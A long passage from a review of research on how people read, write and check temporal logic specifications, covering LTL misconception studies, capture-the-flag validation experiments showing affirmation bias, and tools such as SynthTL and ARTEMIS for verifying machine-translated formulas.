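Some people instead read an unstated "eventually" into a formula. They accept the trace `{ }, {red}` for the bare formula `red` because red comes on at some point. The trace doesn't satisfy the formula, which requires red to be on at the first step.

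### Eventually

One writing question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was

```
F (red ∧ X G ¬red)
```

This requires a step where red is on and after which it never comes on again. The trace `{red}, { }, {red}, { }` satisfies it, even though red is on twice, because `F` can pick the second time. Those who wrote it seem to have assumed that `F` jumps to the first step where red is on. A correct answer also rules out earlier red states:

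```
¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)
```

Fifteen students and at least two formal methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. The faulty formula for the key-and-door task, `F (key ∧ F door)`, has a similar gap.

### Next

The formula `X X X blue` concerns only the state three steps ahead, but beginners sometimes think it also covers the states in between. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, report that three students read `blue → X X X blue` to mean that blue stays on for the next three states. The trace `{blue}, { }, { }, {blue}` satisfies the formula but not this reading.

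The same belief can make a formula much stricter than the rule it is meant to express. For "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row", students gave the answer `G ¬X X X red` eleven times. This formula bans red from the fourth step onwards, so it rejects a trace in which red comes on only once, at step five.

More experienced people made a different timing mistake. In English, "and" often means "and then". Two of the researchers' answers used `red ∧ blue` where they needed `red ∧ X blue`. The trace `{red}, {blue}` satisfies only the second formula.

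Notation caused some errors too. The students used Electrum, a language that writes `X` as `after` and, at the time, inserted an "and" between adjacent terms. One wrong answer began `always (Red after (not Red) ...`, which in English suggests red followed by not red. Electrum parsed the whole answer as requiring red to be both on and off at the same step, and accepted it as a legal formula. As a result of the study, the board of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, agreed to insert the "and" only at line breaks.

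### Why reading is easier than writing

A writer has to put in everything that English leaves unsaid, such as "at every step" or "and not before". A reader at least has the operators on the page. The error counts from the three groups reflect this:

| Misconception | Reading (427 answers) | Writing (398 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Until: the second part need not happen | 34 | 2 |
| Until: the first part must stop | 21 | 0 |
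| "Always" added or left out | 22 | 64 |
| Right condition at the wrong step | 24 | 17 |
| Other missing conditions, including the "eventually" error | 7 | 42 |

People misuse "until" despite its low writing counts. Greenman and colleagues found many other misuses, such as `(G red) U ¬red`, which can hold only if red is off at the first step.

Reading scores also overstate how well people understand formulas, because someone can translate `red U green` as "Red is on until Green is on" and be marked correct without knowing whether green has to come on. This was one reason for adding the trace questions, which require a yes or no answer.

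A person checking a machine's translation has to decide whether the formula matches the instruction, so the errors people make when writing formulas matter as well as the 15% to 24% error rate for reading them. Someone who would write `F (red ∧ X G ¬red)` for "exactly one state" will probably accept it from a language model. The study did not test this directly, since nobody had to approve or reject a finished translation.

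### Finite traces, and a tutor

The 2024 study repeated the three tasks with new groups. The first three groups answered questions about both LTL and LTLf, its finite-trace version, while the beginners answered questions about LTL only.

| Group | Matching wrong | Reading wrong | Writing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, after lectures and LTL homework (2023) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, same course (2024) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
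| 24 researchers, mostly from an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, from a textbook alone | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after one lecture, harder questions | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Matching traces was the easiest task for every group, and writing formulas was the hardest. This suggests that a checker might do better with examples of behaviour than with the formula.

Finite traces also led to new errors. One question used `G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red))`, which is related to the blinking-light formula in *NeuroSTAR*. A finite trace can satisfy this formula only if red never comes on. Seven answers wrongly described a light that goes on, off and on again. The trace `{red}, { }, {red}` fits that description, but nothing follows the last red, so the trace does not satisfy the formula.

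The group then used its catalogue to build a tutoring website, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). The site creates wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by applying one misconception at a time. For instance, it drops the "always" from `G (engine → F headlight)` to make `engine → F headlight`. A learner who picks this option sees a trace that shows the difference, and the site then asks more questions about "always". By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always" or imagining one that wasn't there, which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers.

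The tutor has people choose the formula that fits an English sentence and match traces to formulas, but it doesn't ask them to translate formulas into English. Prasad and colleagues left this out partly because software can't reliably grade English answers and partly because people had done well at it in the earlier study. A checker who wants to practise reading formulas would have to rely on the trace questions.

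### Experience and coursework: the studies of Z

Research on the same problem in another formal language, Z, goes back to the 1990s. Z is a notation based on set theory for describing a program's data and the operations that change it. It has no operators like "until", but its formulas often contain "if", "and" and "not".

Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, ran four experiments with 120 people who had used Z for 4.6 years on average. In the experiment on "if" statements, 40 people read a rule and a fact in Z and chose what followed from them. One rule was that if a reactor's cooler is above its maximum temperature, the reactor's status is not OK. The fact given with it was that the status is not OK. Nothing follows about the temperature, because the status could have another cause, though it is tempting to conclude that the cooler is too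 hot.

People answered 90% of such questions correctly when they concerned realistic systems and 79% when they concerned coloured shapes. In the other experiments, though, the group with abstract material did better on many tasks. *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (1997), by the same researchers, had more encouraging results for "and" and "or". It concluded that formal notation had helped people reason, though they still made mistakes.

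Many participants made the same mistakes. In a small pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that a team reviewing a specification together may overlook such errors. A second checker is therefore less useful than it seems if both checkers have the same misconception.

*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 students in the last third of a course on the specification language Z. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, 79% of those about "if" statements, 66% of those about an "if" inside another "if", and 63% of those about incomplete operations, whose definitions don't cover every situation. The paper concluded that the students knew Z well enough for the second part of the study, on which writing styles people prefer. *STL: Surprisingly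 Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) objects that the best score was for recognising symbols, and that scores fell on questions that needed more than recall. The lower scores matter more for checking machine translations, because nested "if" statements are an obvious place for the scope errors that models often make, and an incomplete operation resembles a formula with a missing condition.

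Experience seems to help more than a short course. In the experiment on "if" statements, people with more years of Z gave more correct answers, and self-rated expertise was the strongest predictor of success. Siu, Leahy and Mann summarise the Vinter studies as showing that short-term coursework helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In the first LTL study, researchers also did better than students. In the 2024 study, however, students fresh from lectures and homework beat the symposium group on all three tasks. That comparison is not quite fair to the researchers, who had no lesson beforehand. Many of them answered in a 15-minute slot, and fewer than half said they knew LTLf well. Still, recent practice with the particular logic may matter as much as years in the field.

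## Two experiments in which people checked rules for a game-playing agent

In the studies of LTL and Z, people read formulas, wrote them or matched them to traces. A checker instead has to accept a whole specification or send it back. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, ran two experiments on this decision.

In the first experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann found that 62 people judged STL specifications correctly 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have scored about 50%. In the second, Hurley and colleagues had some participants draw example behaviours before answering. The 65% average mentioned earlier comes from this experiment.

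### Capture the flag

In the first experiment, a blue agent plays capture the flag on a grid. It must reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. A specification limits where the blue agent may go and when. Participants saw a map and a specification and had to decide whether every path that obeys the specification wins the game. They chose between three answers:

- The specification is valid.
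- It is invalid because no path can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some path satisfies it and still loses.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the blue agent wins as soon as it reaches the flag, if it does so within 30 steps. It starts at X = 1, Y = 1 and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The flag is at X = 8, Y = 8. A red agent stands at X = 5, Y = 5, and the blue agent loses if it comes within one square of the red agent.

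```
EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 8 AND Y = 8)
AND
ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 NOT (X > 3 AND X < 7 AND Y < 6)
```

The last line is supposed to keep the blue agent away from the red one. It closes columns 4 to 6 up to row 5 but leaves row 6 open, and the square at X = 5, Y = 6 is next to the red agent. The specification is invalid because it allows a loss. Changing `Y < 6` to `Y < 7` makes it valid. Changing the deadline for reaching the flag from 30 to 10 makes the specification impossible to satisfy, since the flag is 14 moves away.

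Siu, Leahy and Mann recruited most participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and emailed formal methods research groups to find experts. Everyone completed an introduction to the game and to STL, with practice questions and feedback. Each person then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents per correct answer, and the top scorers earned another $25. These payments gave them a reason to try, but a wrong approval cost them only 67 cents.

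The specifications came in three formats. The first was the raw STL formula. The second was indented text, with English words in place of the symbols and each condition on its own line. The third was a decision tree, a diagram that the reader follows from one condition to the next. Some programs that learn STL formulas from data produce decision trees, and machine learning researchers often describe such trees as inherently interpretable.

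On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, with a standard deviation of 6.1, which the paper's abstract reports as 45% ± 20%. The format made no significant difference. Participants slightly preferred the text, while some found the tree the easiest format and others the hardest. If the three formats were equally common, each received about 620 answers, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points but possibly not one of five.

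The result for the text format matters most for machine translation, because putting the formula back into English is the obvious way to help a checker. The text replaced every symbol with words and people still did badly, so unfamiliar notation can't be the only problem. The text was a literal translation, though, and a language model could write a more natural paraphrase. It is uncertain whether this would help, and the paraphrase could be wrong. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested language models' explanations of logical rules. The explanations received higher quality ratings, but people who read them did no better than people who learned from examples on their own.

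Complexity made no significant difference either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. The specifications covered a narrow range, from 17 to 49 symbols and from two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

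### Affirmation bias

The 45% average combines good results on valid specifications with bad results on invalid ones. Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones when the specification was valid (d = 0.82), but more wrong than right when it allowed a loss (d = −1.12). The effect size d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

Siu, Leahy and Mann suggest two causes for this affirmation bias. People process negative information more slowly and tend to avoid the effort, and they may stop looking once they have found one path that wins. The invented example illustrates the second cause. A natural route to the flag, up column 1 and then along row 8, obeys the specification and wins. A reader who stops after trying this route will approve the specification, because only a path through row 6 reveals the mistake.

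On average, participants scored about five points lower than they would have by approving every specification. Scores varied widely enough that this gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading the specifications improved accuracy over approving them all. Approving everything would still be less safe, because participants did catch some invalid specifications.

The scores don't make clear how many invalid specifications participants caught. Someone who answered "no path can satisfy it" about a specification that allows a loss got no credit, but would still have sent the specification back. Participants may therefore have caught more invalid specifications than they answered correctly.

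The two kinds of invalid specification also carry different risks. Software can usually expose an impossible one, because a planner finds no plan or an agent in training never earns the final reward. A specification that allows a loss produces no such warning, so a person has to find the flaw, and participants were wrong about these specifications more often than they were right.

In practice, most specifications that people check will be correct, and seeing a long series of correct translations might make them approve even more readily. The experiment can't show whether this happens because its participants didn't know how many of the specifications were valid, and Siu, Leahy and Mann leave open how knowing the number would affect the bias.

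They also looked for the bias in older data, reanalysing the trace-matching answers from the first LTL study by Greenman and colleagues. A trace that satisfies the formula corresponds to a valid specification, and one that violates it to an invalid specification. The participants in that study unsurprisingly did better overall, since they had training in LTL, chose between two answers, and judged one trace at a time, whereas the capture-the-flag players had to consider every possible path. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except violating traces among the 11 students who thought aloud. The 57 students in the larger class also found violating traces harder. This is consistent with the main experiment, but a non-significant result from 11 people is weak evidence. Vinter's work on Z is a third source of evidence for the bias.

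### Experts were slightly better and much more confident

People who knew formal methods scored slightly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in how people ranked. Siu, Leahy and Mann read everyone's descriptions of their experience and lowered the ratings of participants who had overrated themselves, for example by counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. This left 13 people in the familiar group, who did not differ significantly from the other 49 in how often they chose each of the three answers.

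The two groups did differ in confidence. The experts were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, with an effect size of 0.12. An experiment with 13 experts could not have detected an effect that small, so the experts may be no worse than the others at judging their own answers. But neither group's confidence would help much in a review process. For example, a team might have one person read every specification and pass only the doubtful ones to a second reader. That saves work only if the first reader has more doubts about the specifications they misjudge.

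Siu, Leahy and Mann point out in the experts' defence that formal methods researchers seldom check specifications by hand. These researchers are trained to construct rules, and this task may depend more on practice at breaking them.

### A claim that papers rarely test

Siu, Leahy and Mann ran their experiment because many papers claim that formal specifications are interpretable. To find out what evidence these papers offer, they searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers, of which 25 made the claim. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach, and none built that research into its algorithm. None of the 25 had anyone other than the authors try to interpret the specifications. One database search will have missed some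 papers, but the choice of search terms probably doesn't explain why all 25 lacked such a test.

Siu's explanation to MIT News was that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability. A formula has exactly one meaning, which makes it useful to a computer, but a reader may still fail to work out what that meaning is.

Newer papers still rely on the same assumption. *Guided by Stars* (2025) describes a classifier that explains its decisions with STL formulas, and assesses the formulas' interpretability by their length and structure. *RESTL* (2025) trains a translator from English to STL, partly by rewarding formulas whose length is close to that of the reference. Human annotators preferred the translator's output to that of other systems, which the paper treats as evidence of better readability. Shorter formulas may well be easier to understand, but preferring a formula doesn't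 show that someone understands it. The capture-the-flag players also preferred the text format, although it didn't help them.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), on robots that follow instructions, is more careful, stating that its guarantee of correct behaviour holds only relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the model of the robot's actions. It leaves to inspection whether the translation expresses what the user meant, which is the step at which the 62 participants did badly.

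### Making people show their work

Hurley and colleagues tried to help people by using active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. A large body of classroom research finds that students learn more this way. In this experiment, people drew paths on the grid. To draw a path that the specification allows, a person must first work out what it allows.

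The game was simpler than capture the flag and had the same rules as the invented example: reach the goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of a red agent. The specifications also used words for the operators, but they were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The only temporal operators were "always" and "eventually", so none of the mistakes could come from "until", which people often misread in LTL. Hurley and colleagues described every location by its coordinates, because a specification that mentioned "distance from goal" and "distance from hostile" would have made the answer obvious.

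Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Four of them explained their reasoning aloud, and the main analysis leaves them out. The other 51 were in three groups:

- **Control.** These participants read the specification and answered.
- **Drawing without feedback.** Before answering "valid", participants had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one path that obeyed it and lost.
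- **Drawing with feedback.** The task was the same, but software checked each path and refused any that broke the specification. After three failures in a row, participants could give up and guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

| Group | Participants | Gave up on the task | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
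| Drawing with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures exclude the eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues identified them afterwards from very short times, nonsensical paths or repeated use of the give-up button. All three groups did better than a coin toss. Drawing roughly doubled the time, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.453). With only about 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five or even ten points.

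The paths people drew show how they had understood the specifications. Participants without feedback knew that they should draw only paths that obeyed the specification, and such a path always existed, but 34% of their paths broke it. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored whole conditions, and some were too short to mean anything. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths. Some of these errors were careless, but many must have come from misreading the specification.

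People could understand a specification well enough to draw winning paths and still approve it when it was invalid. In fact, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rejected it. In the invented example, a person could draw one path along row 7, another along row 8 and a third that switches between the two. All three obey the specification and win, and none goes near row 6. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing may even narrow people's attention to one part of the map.

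The same result suggests that some correct rejections were due to luck. People who rightly called a specification invalid were less likely to have drawn a path that obeyed it. The specification often already ruled out their losing path, so that path did not show that the specification was invalid. The accuracy figures therefore overstate how well people understood what they were rejecting.

For valid specifications the pattern was the opposite, and correct answers tended to accompany compliant paths. This is almost inevitable, because no losing path obeys a valid specification, so anyone who rejects a valid specification by drawing a losing path must have broken its rules.

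The software's feedback could not have solved the problem, because it only shows whether the path a person drew is allowed, not whether some other allowed path loses. In this game, a computer could have searched for an allowed path that loses, because "winning" has an exact definition. A real user's intent has no exact definition apart from the specification, whose correctness is in doubt.

Affirmation bias did not clearly reappear, since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. The drawing task may have offset the bias, because approving a specification required drawing three paths and rejecting it required only one. The smaller sample may also have made the effect harder to detect. The evidence for affirmation bias comes mainly from the first experiment and the older studies of Z and LTL.

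The confidence results did hold up. None of the three groups was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this correlation was stronger for their wrong answers (0.53) than for their right ones (0.32).

In their comments, 14 people described the task as confusing or frustrating. Eight of them had drawn paths without feedback, and only one had received feedback. Four people mentioned trouble with nested conditions. The hardest specification, which only 32% judged correctly, contained a negation, but other specifications with negations were not unusually hard.

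One participant described a better method than the drawing task, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the specification made getting caught impossible, the participant then checked only whether the robot could still run out of time. This method searches directly for a path that would prove the specification invalid, and it would find row 6 quickly.

### Comparing the two scores

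The rise from 45% to 65% looks like progress, but the tests were too different to support that reading.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Levels of nesting | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| To win, the agent must | fetch the flag and bring it home | reach the goal |
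| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

One way to allow for guessing is to measure how far people got from the guessing score towards a perfect one, which was 18% of the way in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This narrows the gap between the experiments but doesn't remove it. The second experiment had longer specifications, which should have made it harder, but it also had an easier game and a third as many questions, which should have made it less tiring. It excluded people who gave up, while the first paper doesn't mention excluding anyone. The control group scored 62% without any help from drawing, so most of the difference must come from the test and the participants.

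Hurley and colleagues conclude that 60% to 70% accuracy would be unacceptable for most real uses of automation. This seems right for anything safety-critical. Even at a 65% detection rate, about a third of mistranslations would still reach training.

### How far the results carry over

Both papers list reasons for caution. Most participants were beginners, who had a short introduction and a single session, whereas the benefits of active learning usually appear over a semester or more. Only seven people in the second experiment rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5, so it provides little evidence about experts. The game was a toy, and wrong approvals harmed nobody. Siu, Leahy and Mann say they do not treat their figure as an estimate of how well people would check a real robot.

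Hurley and colleagues argue that the toy setting makes their result more worrying, since people who can't validate such a simple goal are likely to do worse with a vague one such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". That is plausible for the goal, but the specifications may have been harder to read than those a translator would produce. To see the error in the invented example, a reader has to convert inequalities into squares and compare them with a map. The LTL formula for the key-and-door task contains `G ¬lava`, which a reader can check against "never step on lava" without any geometry. The person who typed the instruction can also compare the formula with it sentence by sentence, whereas the participants had only a goal and a map.

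These experiments are better evidence about long specifications with many coordinates and time limits than about short formulas with well-named propositions. The LTL studies are still the best evidence about short formulas.

*ClarifySTL* (2026) gives a more favourable impression. Ten graduate students and researchers, each with at least three years of STL experience, judged whether machine-written formulas were correct. Three people judged the output for each requirement, and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experienced readers evidently don't answer at random, but they can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a misconception.

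As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The closest work consists of three related studies. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model, then used the experience to improve their prompt. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, studied how students use such descriptions while translating formulas into English. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports a study run under the same MIT ethics protocol as the first experiment, but its 35 participants responded to a box-packing system's behaviour and did not have to read formulas.

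### Trained fault-finders and ready-made edge cases

Siu told MIT News that the results were no reason to abandon formal specifications as a way to explain behaviour to people. The two papers suggest several improvements, one of which is to choose or train checkers differently. Lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants routinely look for cases that satisfy the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, so they might be better at checking specifications than logicians. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on temporal logic.

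The other main suggestion is to have software find the awkward cases. STL is well suited to this because it can measure how narrowly a path satisfies a condition. In the invented example, the path up column 1 and along row 8 stays two squares clear of the forbidden region, while a path that crosses at row 6 satisfies the ban with no margin. A program that looked for such narrow passes could draw the row 6 path on the map without any information about the red agent, and most people would immediately see the problem with it.

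Tools of this kind exist, but the evidence for them is mostly informal. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example signals for a formula. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they had a background in logic. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) tested short machine-written scenarios on people who had just made rules about who may use their devices and data. A scenario in which a friend of a friend asked for access led one participant to replace "friends" with a list of named people. Five participants changed nothing because the scenarios matched what they had intended. Participants rated this check 4.54 out of 5. Scenarios can expose oversights, but high ratings are weak evidence, as the preference for the text format showed.

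*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. Its tool, PICK, starts from several candidate translations of a sentence and shows the user examples on which the candidates disagree. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK eliminates candidates based on these answers. This combines the edge-case idea with another suggestion from the first capture-the-flag paper, that people choose between specifications instead of judging one alone.

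Most of the study concerned other formal languages. One part tested regular expressions, which are patterns that describe strings of text, with 50 people per group. The control group chose from four candidates by reading them, and was right 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the problem. In one problem, about calendar dates, all four candidates were wrong. Only 13 of the 50 people in the control group (26%) said so, while 32 chose one of the wrong patterns and five were unsure. In the two groups that classified examples, 66% and 70% rejected all four. On three small access-control policies, readers scored 40% to 46% and people who classified examples scored 60% to 70%, though not all of these differences were significant.

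The 26% is the most direct measure in these studies of how often people notice that everything they are shown is wrong. It comes from a single problem with unusually long patterns, written in a language other than temporal logic, so it can't be used as a detection rate for temporal logic. It is still consistent with the capture-the-flag experiment, where people also accepted specifications they should have rejected.

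For LTL, Prasad and colleagues had 50 beginners classify traces for three of the problems from the earlier misconception studies. The beginners arrived at the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the LTL-trained participants in those studies. The comparison favours the beginners because their candidate formulas always included the correct one, while the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch. Almost all of the beginners' advantage came from one problem, "red is on in exactly one state".

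## Breaking a long specification into pieces a person can inspect

The specifications in the capture-the-flag experiments had at most 97 symbols. A temporal logic formula for one part of a real computer chip can have almost 500, and few people could check it by reading it from start to finish. Two systems from Stanford University try to make it possible to check such formulas. SynthTL divides a long formula into small ones, and ARTEMIS replaces most of the reading with questions about short traces. Both translate engineers' written requirements rather than instructions for agents, but the methods would be much the same for agent instructions.

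### Checks that run before anyone reads

Software can reject some bad formulas before a person sees them. Three checks are common:

- **Satisfiability.** At least one trace must satisfy the formula. `F door ∧ G ¬door` fails because the door can't both open and stay shut.
- **Non-triviality.** The formula must also rule something out. `door ∨ ¬door` fails because every trace satisfies it.
- **Mutual consistency.** Some trace must satisfy all the formulas for a task at once. `F door` and `G ¬door` each pass the first two checks but fail this one together.

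By Quansah and Bonnah's count, the first check caught 12% of their system's wrong translations and the second caught 7%. None of the checks uses the instruction, so a formula can pass all three and still be wrong. Here is the correct formula for "Every message is eventually delivered", followed by one that a small model produced in tests of *LTLGuard*:

```
G (message → F delivered)
G F delivered
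```

The second formula requires deliveries to continue forever, even if nobody ever sends a message. It is still satisfiable, because a trace with a delivery at every step satisfies it, and nontrivial, because a trace with no deliveries violates it. It is also consistent with other likely requirements, such as "some message will be sent".

A consistency check can expose a mistranslation if the wrong formula contradicts another one. *LTLGuard* gives an example with three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model translated the second as `G ¬request`, meaning that nobody ever makes a request. This contradicts the third requirement, and the checker reported the conflict. But the three requirements already contradict each other, so the checker would also have reported a conflict if the translation had been correct. An engineer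 would have to read the conflicting formulas to discover that one was mistranslated.

Given the wording "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A trace then has to satisfy only one formula, so the contradiction disappears and the check passes.

A stronger check is realisability, which tests whether a system could satisfy the formula whatever its surroundings do. For example, `F door` is satisfiable, but an agent can't guarantee it if someone else controls the lock. Even this check misses omissions. Researchers generated a circuit from a realisable formal specification of the arbiter in AMBA AHB, Arm's standard for moving data around a chip. The arbiter decides which component may use the shared connection, or bus. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from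 Formal Specification*, pointed out that this specification left out a signal giving the type of each transfer. They added it and changed a rule about when a component gives up its lock on the bus.

### SynthTL: one small formula at a time

Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, used the same bus standard to test SynthTL. The system asks a language model to split a text into phrases, and those into shorter phrases, until each is easy to translate. The result is a tree. For the key-and-door task, it could look like this:

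```
"fetch the key, then open the door,
 and never step on lava"                     A ∧ B
  A: "fetch the key, then open the door"     (¬D U C) ∧ F D
     C: "fetch the key"                      key
     D: "open the door"                      door
  B: "never step on lava"                    G ¬E
     E: "step on lava"                       lava
```

An ordinary program then replaces each letter with the formula beside it, which gives `(¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬lava`. Since this step is mechanical, the full formula is right if every small formula fits its phrase and every split preserves the meaning. A person therefore inspects only the small formulas and the splits.

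The language model proposes several splits and formulas for each phrase. A person accepts or rejects each one, and supplies a correct one if all are wrong. They may accept more than one if the phrase is ambiguous. If each of 20 phrases has two acceptable formulas, these combine into about a million possible full formulas, but the person only has to inspect 40 small ones.

SynthTL chooses among the full formulas with a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a design satisfies a formula. This requires a design to test, which hardware engineers usually have. SynthTL works down the tree, and for each choice it first tests the least strict full formulas that include that choice. If the design violates all of these, it would also violate every stricter version, so SynthTL discards the stricter versions without testing them. This removed 50% to 94% of the candidates in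 the experiments. If the design satisfies several formulas, SynthTL returns the strictest. If it satisfies none, SynthTL flags the pieces that contribute to the failure, and the person corrects either a piece or the design.

### The bus case study

The case study covered three modules: the arbiter, the controller, which starts transfers, and the worker, which responds to them. These are the results with GPT-4:

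| | Controller | Worker | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the English text | 436 | 268 | 643 |
| Symbols in the reference formula | 460 | 351 | 490 |
| Pieces in the final tree | 58 | 47 | 61 |
| Formulas and splits inspected | 92 | 81 | 117 |
| Formulas corrected | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| Splits corrected | 12 | 0 | 12 |

SynthTL produced a correct formula for all three modules, but only with a lot of help. For 58 of the 166 pieces, about a third, none of GPT-4's formulas was right, so the person had to supply one. A current model would probably need fewer corrections.

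Splitting also didn't reduce the total reading. The formulas to inspect averaged only 8 to 13 symbols, but together they contained 1.2 to 2.2 times as many symbols as the full formula. The longest had about 60 to 70 symbols, similar in length to the specifications that people often misjudged in the second capture-the-flag experiment.

Mendoza and colleagues call the person who inspects the pieces an oracle, and in their experiment the oracle always chose or supplied a correct piece. They measured how much a person has to inspect but didn't measure how accurately people do it, and they report no test with independent readers. Accuracy matters because errors accumulate across pieces. If each of the arbiter's 61 pieces had a 1% chance of being wrong after inspection, independently of the others, the full formula would be right only about 54% of the time.

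### When the pieces are right and the whole is wrong

The case study gives strong evidence that a language model shouldn't put the pieces together. The older system nl2spec uses a language model for this step. Mendoza and colleagues gave it correct parts for each module, and in all six runs it failed to produce the correct full formula.

Mechanical substitution prevents this error, but it can't fix a bad split. Suppose the language model divides the instruction in a different place:

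```
"fetch the key, then open the door,
 and never step on lava"                      F (A ∧ F B)
  A: "fetch the key"                          key
  B: "open the door, and never step on lava"  F door ∧ G ¬lava
```

The formula for B is a correct translation of its phrase. But in the full formula, B applies only from some point after the agent gets the key, and so does its "never". The trace `{lava}, {key}, {key, door}` satisfies the formula, although the agent crosses lava on its way to the key. (The top line also has the looser version of "then" that lets the door open early.)

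This is a scope error, which language models often make. SynthTL asks the person to inspect the split, so the error is visible. But to notice it, the person has to work out how "never" in one piece interacts with "then" in another, and splitting was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### What an existing design can reveal

For each module, the "design" given to the model checker was the reference formula itself, taken from Godhal and colleagues and rewritten in LTL, so the checker was in effect comparing candidates with the answer. A real design may have bugs. If a person accepts two readings of a phrase and the design satisfies only the wrong one, SynthTL will choose that reading.

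Even a perfect design exposes only mistranslations that are too strict, because it satisfies any formula that is too loose. For example, an agent that does the key task properly satisfies the faulty formula `F (key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava`, so testing that agent would not reveal the error. SynthTL's preference for the strictest formula helps here, but only if the correct formula is among the candidates.

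SynthTL's tool for locating errors has the same limit. Mendoza and colleagues tested it by inserting an operator such as "always" or "not" into a random piece of a correct tree. The more selective version flagged 38.5% of the pieces on average and caught the faulty one 97.1% of the time. They ran the tool only when the change made the design violate the formula, so the results don't cover errors that make a formula too loose.

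A new agent task may have no design. The agent doesn't exist until training is over, and if training on a wrong formula succeeds, the agent will satisfy that formula. Recordings of a person doing the task could replace the design, but like a correct design, they would reveal only formulas that are too strict. Finding one that is too loose requires an example of behaviour that the formula allows and the user would reject.

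### ARTEMIS: structured English and short traces

ARTEMIS generates such examples. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, argue that inspecting even small formulas can be as hard as writing them. Two of the four researchers work at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their system combines three techniques:

1. **Translation into structured natural language.** This is English with a restricted grammar, which software can convert into temporal logic by fixed rules. ARTEMIS mostly uses FRETish, the language of a requirements tool called FRET. A FRETish sentence has slots for when a rule applies, what triggers it, how soon the system must respond, and what the response is. A language model splits the requirement into fragments and suggests several ways to fill each slot. For "exceeding sensor limits", it might suggest "upon limit", which refers to the moment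 the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever limit", which refers to every such moment. The user confirms that the fragments leave nothing out.
2. **Traces for one fragment at a time.** ARTEMIS derives a small formula for each fragment. In an autopilot requirement with five signals, the user can judge the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" from traces that show only the *pullup* signal.
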